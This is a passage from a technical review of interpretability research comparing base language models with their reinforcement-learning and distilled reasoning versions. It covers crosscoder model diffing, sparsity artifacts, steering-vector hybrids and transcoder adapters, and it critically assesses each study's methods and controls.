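Relative size does not depend on where the directions point. A feature with directions (2, 0) and (0, 2) also scores 0.5, although the two models use it quite differently. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a Claude-like base model with a fine-tuned version and found that most shared features had closely aligned directions, but some had unrelated or even opposite ones. Measuring only relative size can therefore overstate how well the base model is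 preserved.

### Fewer new features than SFT

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with SFT. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. They then trained crosscoders on activations from the middle layer, using 200 million tokens of reasoning text and 200 million of general text.

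Most features had a relative size near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable number near 0, which the SFT model seemed to have lost. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. The pattern was the same in a crosscoder trained on all three models at once and in a repeat of the experiment with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

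The training method may not explain the whole difference, although Shi and colleagues attribute it solely to the method because both models learned from the same problems. The SFT learning rate was 0.00005, fifty times the GRPO rate, and the SFT text came from another model. As in the weight comparisons, either factor could explain part of the gap. The experiment does show that a typical SFT recipe altered more features than a typical reinforcement learning recipe, which is useful to someone choosing between released models.

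Shi and colleagues also tracked the changes during training, using five checkpoints per run and a separate crosscoder for each. At every checkpoint they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. In the SFT run, many features stayed on the list from early on, whereas in the GRPO run the lists for neighbouring checkpoints hardly overlapped until near the end. They conclude that SFT quickly settles on a set of features while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising them.

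Random variation in crosscoder training may explain the turnover. If reinforcement learning creates almost no specific features, the top 50 will have only slightly higher relative sizes than thousands of others, and small differences between crosscoder training runs could change which ones rank highest. Training several crosscoders on the same GRPO checkpoint would show how much of the turnover comes from the crosscoders.

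### False differences from the L1 penalty

A crosscoder needs some pressure to use only a few features at a time. Shi and colleagues used the original method, an L1 penalty, which adds a cost in proportion to each feature's strength and the sizes of its two directions:

$$\|h_0-\hat h_0\|^2 + \|h_1-\hat h_1\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k\big(\|d_{0,k}\| + \|d_{1,k}\|\big)$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this penalty makes shared features look specific to one model.

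One of these errors is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $s$ to a model's activations. The crosscoder estimates this contribution as the value $c$ that minimises $(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which gives $c = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a feature that contributes 1.0 in the trained model and 0.4 in the base model gets estimates of 0.6 and 0. Its relative size, the trained model's share of the total, is then 1, although the true value is about 0.71.

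The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate copies. A shared feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $1 \times (1+1) = 2$. A base-only copy and a trained-only copy each have a penalty of 1, which also adds up to 2. The crosscoder can therefore split a concept that both models have into two features that each appear exclusive to one model.

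To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that seems exclusive to the trained model and test how well its direction explains the base model's activations. They fit a scaling factor $\beta$ for each model and compare them:

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{trained}}}$$

A feature absent from the base should have a ratio near 0, and a shared feature should have a ratio near 1. In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, an L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder wrongly labelled far fewer features as chat-only. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of the strongest features per token and sets the others to zero. It therefore doesn't push small directions towards zero, and splitting a concept into two features uses an extra place among those kept.

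Both errors exaggerate the difference between a trained model and its base, so some of the SFT features in Shi and colleagues' study are probably false. They would also add false features to the reinforcement learning model, but the study found few features there, so the errors can't explain why reinforcement learning appears to preserve the base model.

Other work also casts doubt on the finding that SFT adds many features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* concludes that SFT mostly repurposes features the base model already has and suppresses some others. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on text written by a larger Qwen3 model that had been trained with GRPO. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, every feature stayed close to 0.5. Yu, Ye and colleagues suggest that their result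 differs from Shi and colleagues' because of the source of the text, but the two studies also used different sparsity rules. Until someone compares both kinds of SFT with the same crosscoder, the contrast with reinforcement learning will remain uncertain, because it is unclear whether SFT adds many features.

### Real differences that crosscoders miss

The main objective has the opposite bias, toward shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error in both models and an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. Suppose a feature removes 3 units of error from each model that uses it and adds 1 unit of penalty in each. The net benefit is 4 if both models use it and 2 if only one does, so when the dictionary has room for only one more feature, the objective favors the shared one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated data. In real models, they found that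 exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

The crosscoder is likely to capture a new feature from reinforcement learning less reliably than one both models share, especially if the new feature fires rarely, for example only when a proof has reached a dead end. It may omit the feature or merge it with others. This bias may partly explain why the base model's features appear to be preserved.

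Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK instead of L1 still miss part of the difference between a base model and its chat version, according to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025). To measure how much of the behavioural difference a crosscoder captures in Gemma 2 2B, Dumas, Minder and Nanda added its estimate of the activation difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the output with the chat model's own. This closed 60% of the gap in KL divergence, but so did adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. An SAE trained directly on the difference $h_1 - h_0$ closed 88%, so it may be a better tool for small changes such as those from reinforcement learning.

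Because the crosscoder uses one list of feature strengths for both models, it also doesn't show which model made a feature fire. Reinforcement learning could make a feature fire twice as often without changing its direction in either model, and its relative size would still be 0.5.

When selecting features that explain the benefits of reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues run each model separately through its own half of the encoder. Yu and colleagues show that this can fail when the two models have nearly identical activations, because the crosscoder's output then depends almost entirely on the sum of the two encoders. If a feature needs a total encoder weight of 2 for some direction, weights of 1 and 1 would work, and so would 3 and −1. Training does little to favor one pair over another, so the split depends largely on the random starting values. A feature could therefore seem strong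 or absent in a model when only that model's half of the encoder is used.

Yu and colleagues instead put the same model's activations into both halves, so that only the well-determined sum matters. They call this the swap readout. One of the models they read this way was JustRL, which was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. No feature had more than half of its total decoder size in JustRL. That crosscoder covered three models, so a feature would have to be larger in JustRL than in the other two combined to pass that threshold.

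However, the features fired at different rates. On the same held-out text, a feature for "Wait" fired 34% less often in JustRL than in its starting model, one for "So" and "Therefore" fired 36% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 52% more often. Reinforcement learning seems to have kept the same features and changed when some of them fire, which a count of new features would not show. JustRL started from a distilled model, though, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning on a base model.

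Small changes of this kind can affect accuracy. Yu and colleagues took the feature changes produced by a short SFT stage and added them to the activations of a model that had skipped that stage. The model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. When they assigned the same changes to the wrong features, the score was 15.9%.

### Very large activations

A few values in a language model's activations can be far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, because of such values, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of all the variation in the middle layers of ten models. When one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain almost all of the total while missing much of what lies outside that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of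 the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the main direction.

The main direction also distorts lists of important features. Different training runs build it from different sets of features, and removing a single one of these features can do a lot of damage. In the most affected models, an average of 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run.

Delisle and Tan tested SAEs, not crosscoders, so the consequences for model comparisons are partly a guess. A base model and its reasoning version probably have almost the same dominant direction. A crosscoder could then reconstruct both models' activations almost perfectly while missing much of what training changed, which would make the base look better preserved than it is. But if the crosscoder splits the dominant direction among many features, some might by chance be larger in one model and look like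 new features.

Researchers who switch from an L1 penalty to BatchTopK to avoid false exclusive features may instead get unstable rankings, which the L1 penalty largely prevents. Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK on Qwen-based models at a middle layer, where the risk is probably highest. A simple precaution is to remove the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back afterwards. In the affected models Delisle and Tan tested, this raised the share of top features that recurred in another run to between 73% and 99.5%.

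### Do the selected features cause the improvement?

A feature can differ between two models for reasons unrelated to the skill that training improved. Shi and colleagues looked for features that explain why training on mathematics also raised scores on general knowledge and science questions. They took questions that only the reinforcement learning model answered correctly, and selected features that were more active in that model than in the base model on all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

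They then set these features to zero in the reinforcement learning models, and in a separate experiment raised them to a fixed high value in the base models. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points on the selected questions:

| Test | Qwen3-4B, features zeroed after RL | Qwen3-4B-Base, features raised | Qwen2.5-7B, features zeroed after RL | Qwen2.5-7B base, features raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
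| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the features control generalisation, but their choice of questions makes the seemingly impressive results hard to interpret. They chose questions on which the reinforcement learning model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the reinforcement learning model's score and raise the base model's.

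OpenBookQA has four options per question, so replacing each wrong answer with one of the other three at random would correct a third of them, a gain of 33 points. Raising the features produced gains of 36.3 and 12.5 points. The team also tested the features on PIQA, which was not used to select them. PIQA has two options per question, so random guessing would correct half of the base models' errors. Raising the features corrected 28% and 33%. The paper reports no control with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model, regardless of which features are raised.

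It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning improved commonsense reasoning in either model. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on CommonsenseQA from 20.1%, about what guessing gives with five options, to 50.5%. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before reinforcement learning, so a base model of similar size can answer most of these questions, and the smaller model may mainly have learned to handle the test's format. Reinforcement learning reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score slightly, to 76.1%, so the questions selected from that test come from a change that lowered the score overall.

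In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics using GRPO and LoRA. The features that a crosscoder scored as specific to one of the two models recurred when the researchers trained crosscoders from other random seeds. But in 100 paired comparisons with a control, removing these features had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of removing random features of matched magnitude.

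The features may still matter. If the two kinds of removal gave different results in 20 of the 100 comparisons, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the experiment could easily miss an effect of 5 points. It would probably have detected an effect as large as those Shi and colleagues report, though the two studies use different models, tests and ways of selecting features.

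Two further controls compared the base model with itself. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders found any model-specific features. When the two sides received activations from different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the comparison with the GRPO model, and these features recurred across seeds about as consistently. So the method responds to real differences, but a difference in the text alone can produce a large and stable set of "model-specific" features.

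It is still worth checking whether features recur across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that recurring SAE features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. But a feature can be useful for both without helping the model solve mathematics problems. The model-specific features in Fujisawa and Kondo's comparison were few and reproducible. This is consistent with a slight shift in the base model's activations, and is not evidence that the crosscoder found the source of the improvement.

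### Tool calling in Qwen2.5-3B

Learning to call tools might leave clearer traces, because the model has to write its requests in an exact format that a base model rarely produces. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with ToolRL, a version that another team had trained to call tools by reinforcement learning. They trained 48 crosscoders with different settings. In 36 of them, they reserved between 3% and 10% of the dictionary's features for each model and forced those features to have no direction in the other model.

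This design counters the bias towards shared features, but it reserves a share of features for each model, so even two identical models would have exclusive features. The number of exclusive features in such a crosscoder therefore isn't evidence that reinforcement learning added anything.

The team replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and let the model continue writing. They counted how often it named one of the tools listed in the prompt, using 100 prompts:

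| | ToolRL | Qwen2.5-3B base |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 19% | 0% |
| Reconstructed activations, average of 48 crosscoders | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| Reconstructed activations, lowest and highest | 26% to 83% | 0% to 20% |

Shportko and colleagues describe the rise in the base model as capability spillover, meaning that some of the tool-calling skill passed into it through the jointly trained dictionary. They report an average rise of 6.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0 across the crosscoders. The average is clearly above zero for this pair of models and these prompts, but an individual crosscoder may transfer nothing. The base model never produced the required call format with any of the 48 crosscoders. It only mentioned suitable tools in ordinary prose, which is a small part of the skill.

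The ToolRL result makes the transfer explanation less convincing. A faithful reconstruction should have left ToolRL's score near 19%, but every crosscoder raised it. Half of the crosscoders' training examples were about tool use, so the reconstruction may shift any activations towards patterns typical of such text. The same effect could explain the base model's 6.8% without any contribution from reinforcement learning. An SAE trained on the same examples, but only on the base model's activations, would test this.

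In a separate experiment, the team strengthened individual features in ToolRL. Multiplying one ToolRL-only feature's contribution by 32 raised the share of responses that named a listed tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). The feature fires on formatting markers around tool calls. In one example, the prompt listed several tools but contained no clear request, and the unmodified model responded with a request for more details. With the feature strengthened, the model generated a made-up request about splitting a list, then called a tool to answer it. The scoring counted this as a success, though asking for details was arguably the better response.

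The 65-point gain was the best of many combinations of features and strengths, and the team hasn't repeated it on new prompts. The skill isn't confined to the reserved features, since strengthening 38 shared features raised the score by 62.5 points, and an ordinary crosscoder with no reserved features reached 70 points with 33 features. Shportko and colleagues note that they measured how readily the model calls tools and didn't test how well the base model could do with a better prompt. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made an existing ability easier to trigger.

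### "Wait" features in a distilled model

One of the most detailed crosscoder studies of reasoning, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examines the word "wait", which often comes just before a model rechecks its work. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its Llama base. They call the first model R1 for short, but it is a distilled model, so the study is evidence about how a model represents rechecking, not about the effects of reinforcement learning.

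They estimated how much each of 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of "wait" as the next token, and examined the 50 strongest in each direction. More of the 50 that lowered it than of the 50 that raised it appeared exclusive to the distilled model. However, the crosscoder used an L1 penalty, and the team warns readers not to rely heavily on this classification.

Steering gave better evidence that the features matter. Strengthening some of them made the model return to an earlier step, express uncertainty or move towards a conclusion, although the team chose these examples from continuations of a single problem about prime numbers. The team also strengthened four features, one at a time, on 100 problems from MATH500. The model rechecked its work more, which made its solutions 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy was between 79% and 84% for three of the features, compared with 81% without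 steering, and fell to 61% for the fourth.

JustRL's "Wait" feature fits with this. Distillation through SFT had already taught its starting model to write "Wait" often, and reinforcement learning then made the feature fire about a third less.

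## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

A stricter test than comparing features is to try to rebuild the reasoning model. Researchers take the base model, add a few parts that they understand, and measure how much of the reasoning model's advantage comes back:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{rebuilt}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the rebuilt model 70%, the added parts recover 75% of the gap. A figure near 100% would mean that the parts are an adequate description of what training added, though other descriptions might do as well. The test is only fair if the parts don't bring the reasoning model's answers with them.

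In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) call this approach constructive model diffing. They divide reasoning into mechanisms, such as doing a calculation or checking a result, and heuristics for when to use each one. They argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches the heuristics, because the base model already has the mechanisms. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and changed a great deal before ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The method and results below come from the latest version unless stated otherwise.

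### Finding the behaviours and training a vector for each

The first step is to list the behaviours. The researchers average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it writes, then train an SAE with only 5 to 50 features on the averages. Only a few features can be active in one sentence, so in effect the SAE sorts sentences into groups. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a description. The SAEs they selected have 5 to 15 categories, with titles such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations". The sentences come from answers to a multi-subject exam, and some categories are not ways of reasoning, such as "Legal Findings and Conclusions" for the smallest model.

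When the team retrained one SAE from five random seeds, 93.3% of its features had a match in another run, far more than the about 30% reported for large SAEs. This figure may overstate how reproducible the features are. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.7, and according to an appendix to the paper's first version, directions within a single SAE often had similarities near 1. If that was also true here, unrelated features could easily have matched.

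An SAE feature describes the reasoning model's activations, but adding its direction to the base model won't necessarily produce the behaviour. The team therefore trains a separate vector for each category:

1. The reasoning model answers 9,794 questions, mostly on mathematics and science, writing up to 2,048 tokens for each.
2. The base model reads these answers. At each token, the researchers check whether its most probable next token is the one that the reasoning model wrote. Where it isn't, they record a disagreement.
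3. They run the reasoning model's activations at that position through the SAE and label the disagreement with the strongest category, $c$.
4. They add a vector for that category to the base model's activations $h$, about 37% of the way through its layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha_c(h)\,v_c$$

Training adjusts the vector $v_c$ and a small network that sets its strength $\alpha_c$ so that the base model gives a higher probability to the reasoning model's token. The base model's weights stay fixed.

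### Steering where the models disagree

The finished hybrid runs both models together, and each predicts the next token separately. If the predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category, the hybrid steers the base model with the corresponding vector, and the base model predicts again.

The researchers built hybrids for nine pairs and tested them on GSM8K, MATH500 and 1,000 further competition problems. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained with reinforcement learning alone. QwQ-32B, from the Qwen team, was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning.

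| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 76% (average of the four ORZ pairs) | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | As above | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | As above | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | As above | 12.2% |
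| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | Almost none | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | Almost none | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT | About 15–20% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT | About 15–20% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | About 20% | 22.7% |

The abstract gives 11% as the average for SFT. The four distilled pairs seem to average slightly less, so the figure may include QwQ.

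The last column also shows how often the models disagreed, since the hybrid steers only at those positions. The distilled model and ORZ-32B share the same 32-billion-weight base, but the distilled model disagreed with it about twice as often. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model's outputs closer to its base than SFT does. But the shares vary a lot between problems. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the standard deviation is 22 points, almost as large as the average.

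How often the two models disagree also depends on which model wrote the text they are reading. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on five million tokens written by the distilled model. The two models' top predictions differed at 39.2% of positions. In the hybrid experiments, the text came mostly from the base model's predictions, which probably lowers the number of disagreements.

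### What changed from the first version

The first version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) covered the four distilled pairs and QwQ, but no ORZ models. Its best result was for QwQ. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%, so the hybrid recovered 91% of the gap. The latest version reports that the hybrid recovers about 20% of the gap for the same pair, averaged over three tests.

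| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the base model | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Only asks it to answer the question |
| Strength of steering | Tries several strengths, and the reasoning model's probabilities decide which token to keep | A small trained network sets it |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1% of the gap on MATH500 | About 15–20% over three tests |
| QwQ-32B | 91% of the gap on MATH500 | About 20% over three tests |

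Several things changed at once, so no single cause of the fall has been established, but the old way of choosing tokens is a likely explanation. For the smaller models, the hybrid tried ten steering strengths and five ranges of tokens to steer, then kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. With fewer options, recovery on MATH500 fell from 58.2% to 38.7% for the 14-billion-weight pair and from 17.7% to zero for the smallest. Much of the original success may therefore have come from the reasoning model's selection of the next token.

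The first version suggested that both distillation and reinforcement learning mainly teach a model when to use its existing abilities, but the latest version holds that distillation installs new mechanisms.

QwQ also changed groups. An earlier conference abstract for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* listed five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones. The final version has four of each and puts QwQ in a separate mixed group. This is reasonable, since QwQ went through SFT, but counting it with the reinforcement learning models would lower their average from 76% to about 65%.

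### Do base models already know how to reason?

The title's claim depends on how much of the hybrid's success comes from the base model. The first version tested this with three weakened hybrids, using QwQ and MATH500. All three kept a general "bias" vector that the team trained alongside the category vectors.

| Hybrid | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 63.4% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% |
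| Random category at each token | 77.8% |
| Random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

The full hybrid beats the others by about seven points, which is too much to attribute to chance on 500 problems. So the trained directions matter, and so does using the right category at each moment. But nearly two-thirds of the improvement, 13.4 of the 21 points, comes from the bias vector alone, which is the same for calculating, planning and checking.

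These controls don't rule out help from the reasoning model itself. In the latest version, the hybrid steers only when the reasoning model would have written a different token, so the decision to steer also signals a possible mistake. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, with 56 as its second choice. The reasoning model predicts 56, so the hybrid applies the "Performing Calculations" vector, which pushes the base model away from 54. The hybrid gets the right answer, but the reasoning model did the arithmetic that exposed the error, so it contributed more than the decision of when to calculate.

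The first version argued that 15 vectors hold too little information to write correct solutions to hundreds of different problems, but choosing when to use each vector also conveys information. In a 500-token answer with 6% of tokens steered, choosing among 15 categories 30 times can convey up to 117 bits, and the choice of which 30 tokens to steer can convey about 160 more. A three-digit answer needs only about 10 bits, so there is plenty of room to pass one across in this way, though nobody has shown that the hybrid does so.

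The distilled pairs provide a partial check, because their hybrids received the same kind of help more often yet recovered much less. The evidence therefore supports the contrast between the two kinds of training better than it supports the 76% figure itself. The contrast is strongest at 32 billion weights, where ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B share a base model and a prompt.

Still, distillation may not have installed new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues infer that it did by elimination. The reasoning models perform similarly and their categories are of similar quality, so they conclude that the vectors must be failing. But the models differ in other ways. An ORZ model stays closer to its base, so where the two disagree, the base model may already rank the right token a close second, and almost any reasonable steering vector would be enough to make it choose that token. The limit of 2,048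 tokens could also matter. Hu and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes about 4,000 tokens per MATH500 problem. If the other distilled models write similar amounts, their vectors were trained mostly on the first halves of solutions. In the 14-billion-weight pair, 82% of the steering on MATH500 was for "Problem Restatement", which is at least consistent with this.

The base model's plain prompt also makes the 76% harder to interpret. The researchers chose it so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But without an instruction to work step by step, a base model may do badly for reasons that a better prompt would fix, so a better prompt alone could produce some of the improvement attributed to steering. For ORZ-0.5B, 32% of the steering on GSM8K was for "Answer Declarations", so some of the gain may come from stating answers clearly.

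Much of the advantage of these ORZ models seems to depend on a small share of tokens, where a simple intervention can move the base model towards the better choice. This agrees with the pass@k results, in which base models often found the right solution but not reliably. It is a weaker claim than the title's, and it doesn't show that a base model could reason as well if it were told only when to do what.

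### A backtracking direction that works in only one model

Evidence from one of the distilled pairs also counts against the idea that SFT builds its mechanisms from nothing. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B to find the origin of backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another.

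The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran the same text through both models and, for each model separately, computed

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ before backtracking}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ before any sentence})$$

The activations came from layer 10 of 32, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Those tokens are usually at the start of the previous sentence, so the vector can't simply encode the word "Wait".

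The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far higher than random directions in a space of this size would have. But neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the representation and that fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour.

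They compared the vector with several alternatives, including random noise, the average activation, and vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem. The vector's effect was clearly larger than any of theirs, although noise also made the model write "Wait" more often. The vector didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", which suggests it represents something more abstract than those words.

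It is unclear what the direction represents. It is present to some degree in much of the distilled model's text, and it doesn't reliably indicate where backtracking will occur. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals working together. The base model may only have been detecting that the text was hesitant, since all of it came from the distilled model.

The measure of success was also rough, since it counted the words "wait" and "hmm". At the highest steering strength checked, GPT-4o classified fewer than half of the sentences flagged by these words as backtracking. The researchers accepted about 83% of the flagged sentences they judged themselves. The measure would also miss any case where a base model reconsidered a step without using either word.

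These results can be reconciled with the hybrid's failure on the same pair. If SFT taught the model a new response to a signal the base model already had, then strengthening that signal in the base model would achieve little, because the base model lacks the response. "New mechanism" and "repurposed representation" may then describe two parts of one change, the new response and the existing signal that triggers it.

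### Transcoder adapters

Hu and colleagues used far more parts to rebuild another distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Because the distilled model was trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's text, their results apply to that kind of training and not to reinforcement learning.

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder adapter is a sparse network that approximates how training changed the MLP:

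$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects a pattern in $x$, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what is added to the output. Each such row and column together form a feature. Unlike a crosscoder feature, an adapter feature always represents a change from the base model, because the base MLP supplies the rest of the output.

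The researchers gave the adapter 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers and trained it on about 380 million tokens of reasoning text. They trained it to match the distilled model's hidden activations as well as its predictions. Training also used mixtures of the rebuilt and distilled models, in which activations from either model passed through the remaining layers of the other. This discourages one layer from compensating for another's errors.

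The rebuilt model keeps the distilled model's attention and embeddings, so these might have been enough to produce the reasoning without any adapter. To check, the team also tested the distilled model with base MLPs and nothing added. The table gives the share of tokens at which each model's top prediction differs from that of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model | Top prediction differs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2% |
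| Distilled model with base MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| The same, with its MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The sparsest adapter uses an average of 0.1 features per layer for each token, or about three across the network. The densest uses a hundred times as many and comes close to direct fine-tuning, the practical limit for this training data. On mathematics and science tests, the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from distillation, and the answers were about as long as the distilled model's. Without an adapter, the model with base MLPs showed little sign of long reasoning.

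So a distilled model can be rebuilt from its base, though not with only a dozen or so vectors. The two methods aren't directly comparable, because the adapter has 229,000 features and keeps the trained attention. Still, the adapter's result is a good reason not to take the hybrids' low recovery as proof that distillation adds something such methods can't reproduce.

### Which features make the model hesitate

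Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 adapter features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, which respond to punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% were related to distinctive reasoning behaviour. About 3% of MLP neurons fell into the reasoning group in both the base and the distilled model.

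The paper suggests that training may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning-specific machinery, but calls the count a rough measure. That caution is justified because the text consisted of worked solutions to technical problems, so many features would respond to technical content whatever their function. The count also gives equal weight to a feature that barely affects the output and one that determines the next token.

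The text that activates a feature can be a misleading guide to the feature's role. The researchers traced what led the model to write "Wait" after it had correctly answered 70 to a competition problem about number bases. The strongest influences were features that promote words such as "Wait". These were influenced in turn by features that respond only to formatting at the start of the prompt, and whose activating text suggests no connection with doubt. The answer itself had no meaningful influence, and no feature seemed to check it.

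The model may therefore produce hesitant text largely out of habit, rather than because it is checking its reasoning. But we can't tell from the trace, because it only breaks down the changes to the MLPs. A check carried out by the distilled model's attention, or by computation already present in the base MLPs, would not appear as a feature.

To test the two groups of features, the team identified 4,812 that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to the prompt's format, together 2.4% of the total. They removed them from the adapter, and in a separate experiment added them alone to the model with base MLPs:

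| Features | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after removal | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens when added alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation words | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prompt format | – | 0.2 |
| Both groups | 0.5 | 8.2 |

The model with the full adapter generated "Wait" 5.5 times per 1,000 tokens, while the model with base MLPs almost never did. Adding both groups of features had a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of adding each alone, so the features seem to work together. Removing or adding these 5,623 features had more effect than removing or adding as many as 50,000 random ones.

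Without the two groups of features, answers were less than half as long. Accuracy dropped from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025 but didn't fall on MATH500, another competition set or a test of graduate-level science. The team then suppressed the same features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B itself. Cancelling them at full strength made the text incoherent, but cancelling them at half strength shortened the answers with only a slight loss of accuracy.

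R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned to hesitate by training on another model's solutions, so it may have picked up many hesitations that never improved its answers. A model that learned to hesitate because hesitating was rewarded could lose more accuracy if these features were removed.

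## Whether base-model interpretability carries over

Many tools for looking inside language models come from work on base models, and reusing them on reasoning models would save a lot of effort. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged.
2. So the reasoning model performs largely the same computations as its base.
3. So the base model's features still exist in the reasoning model, and so do its circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out particular tasks.
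4. So the SAEs, probes and steering vectors that researchers made for the base model also work on the reasoning model.

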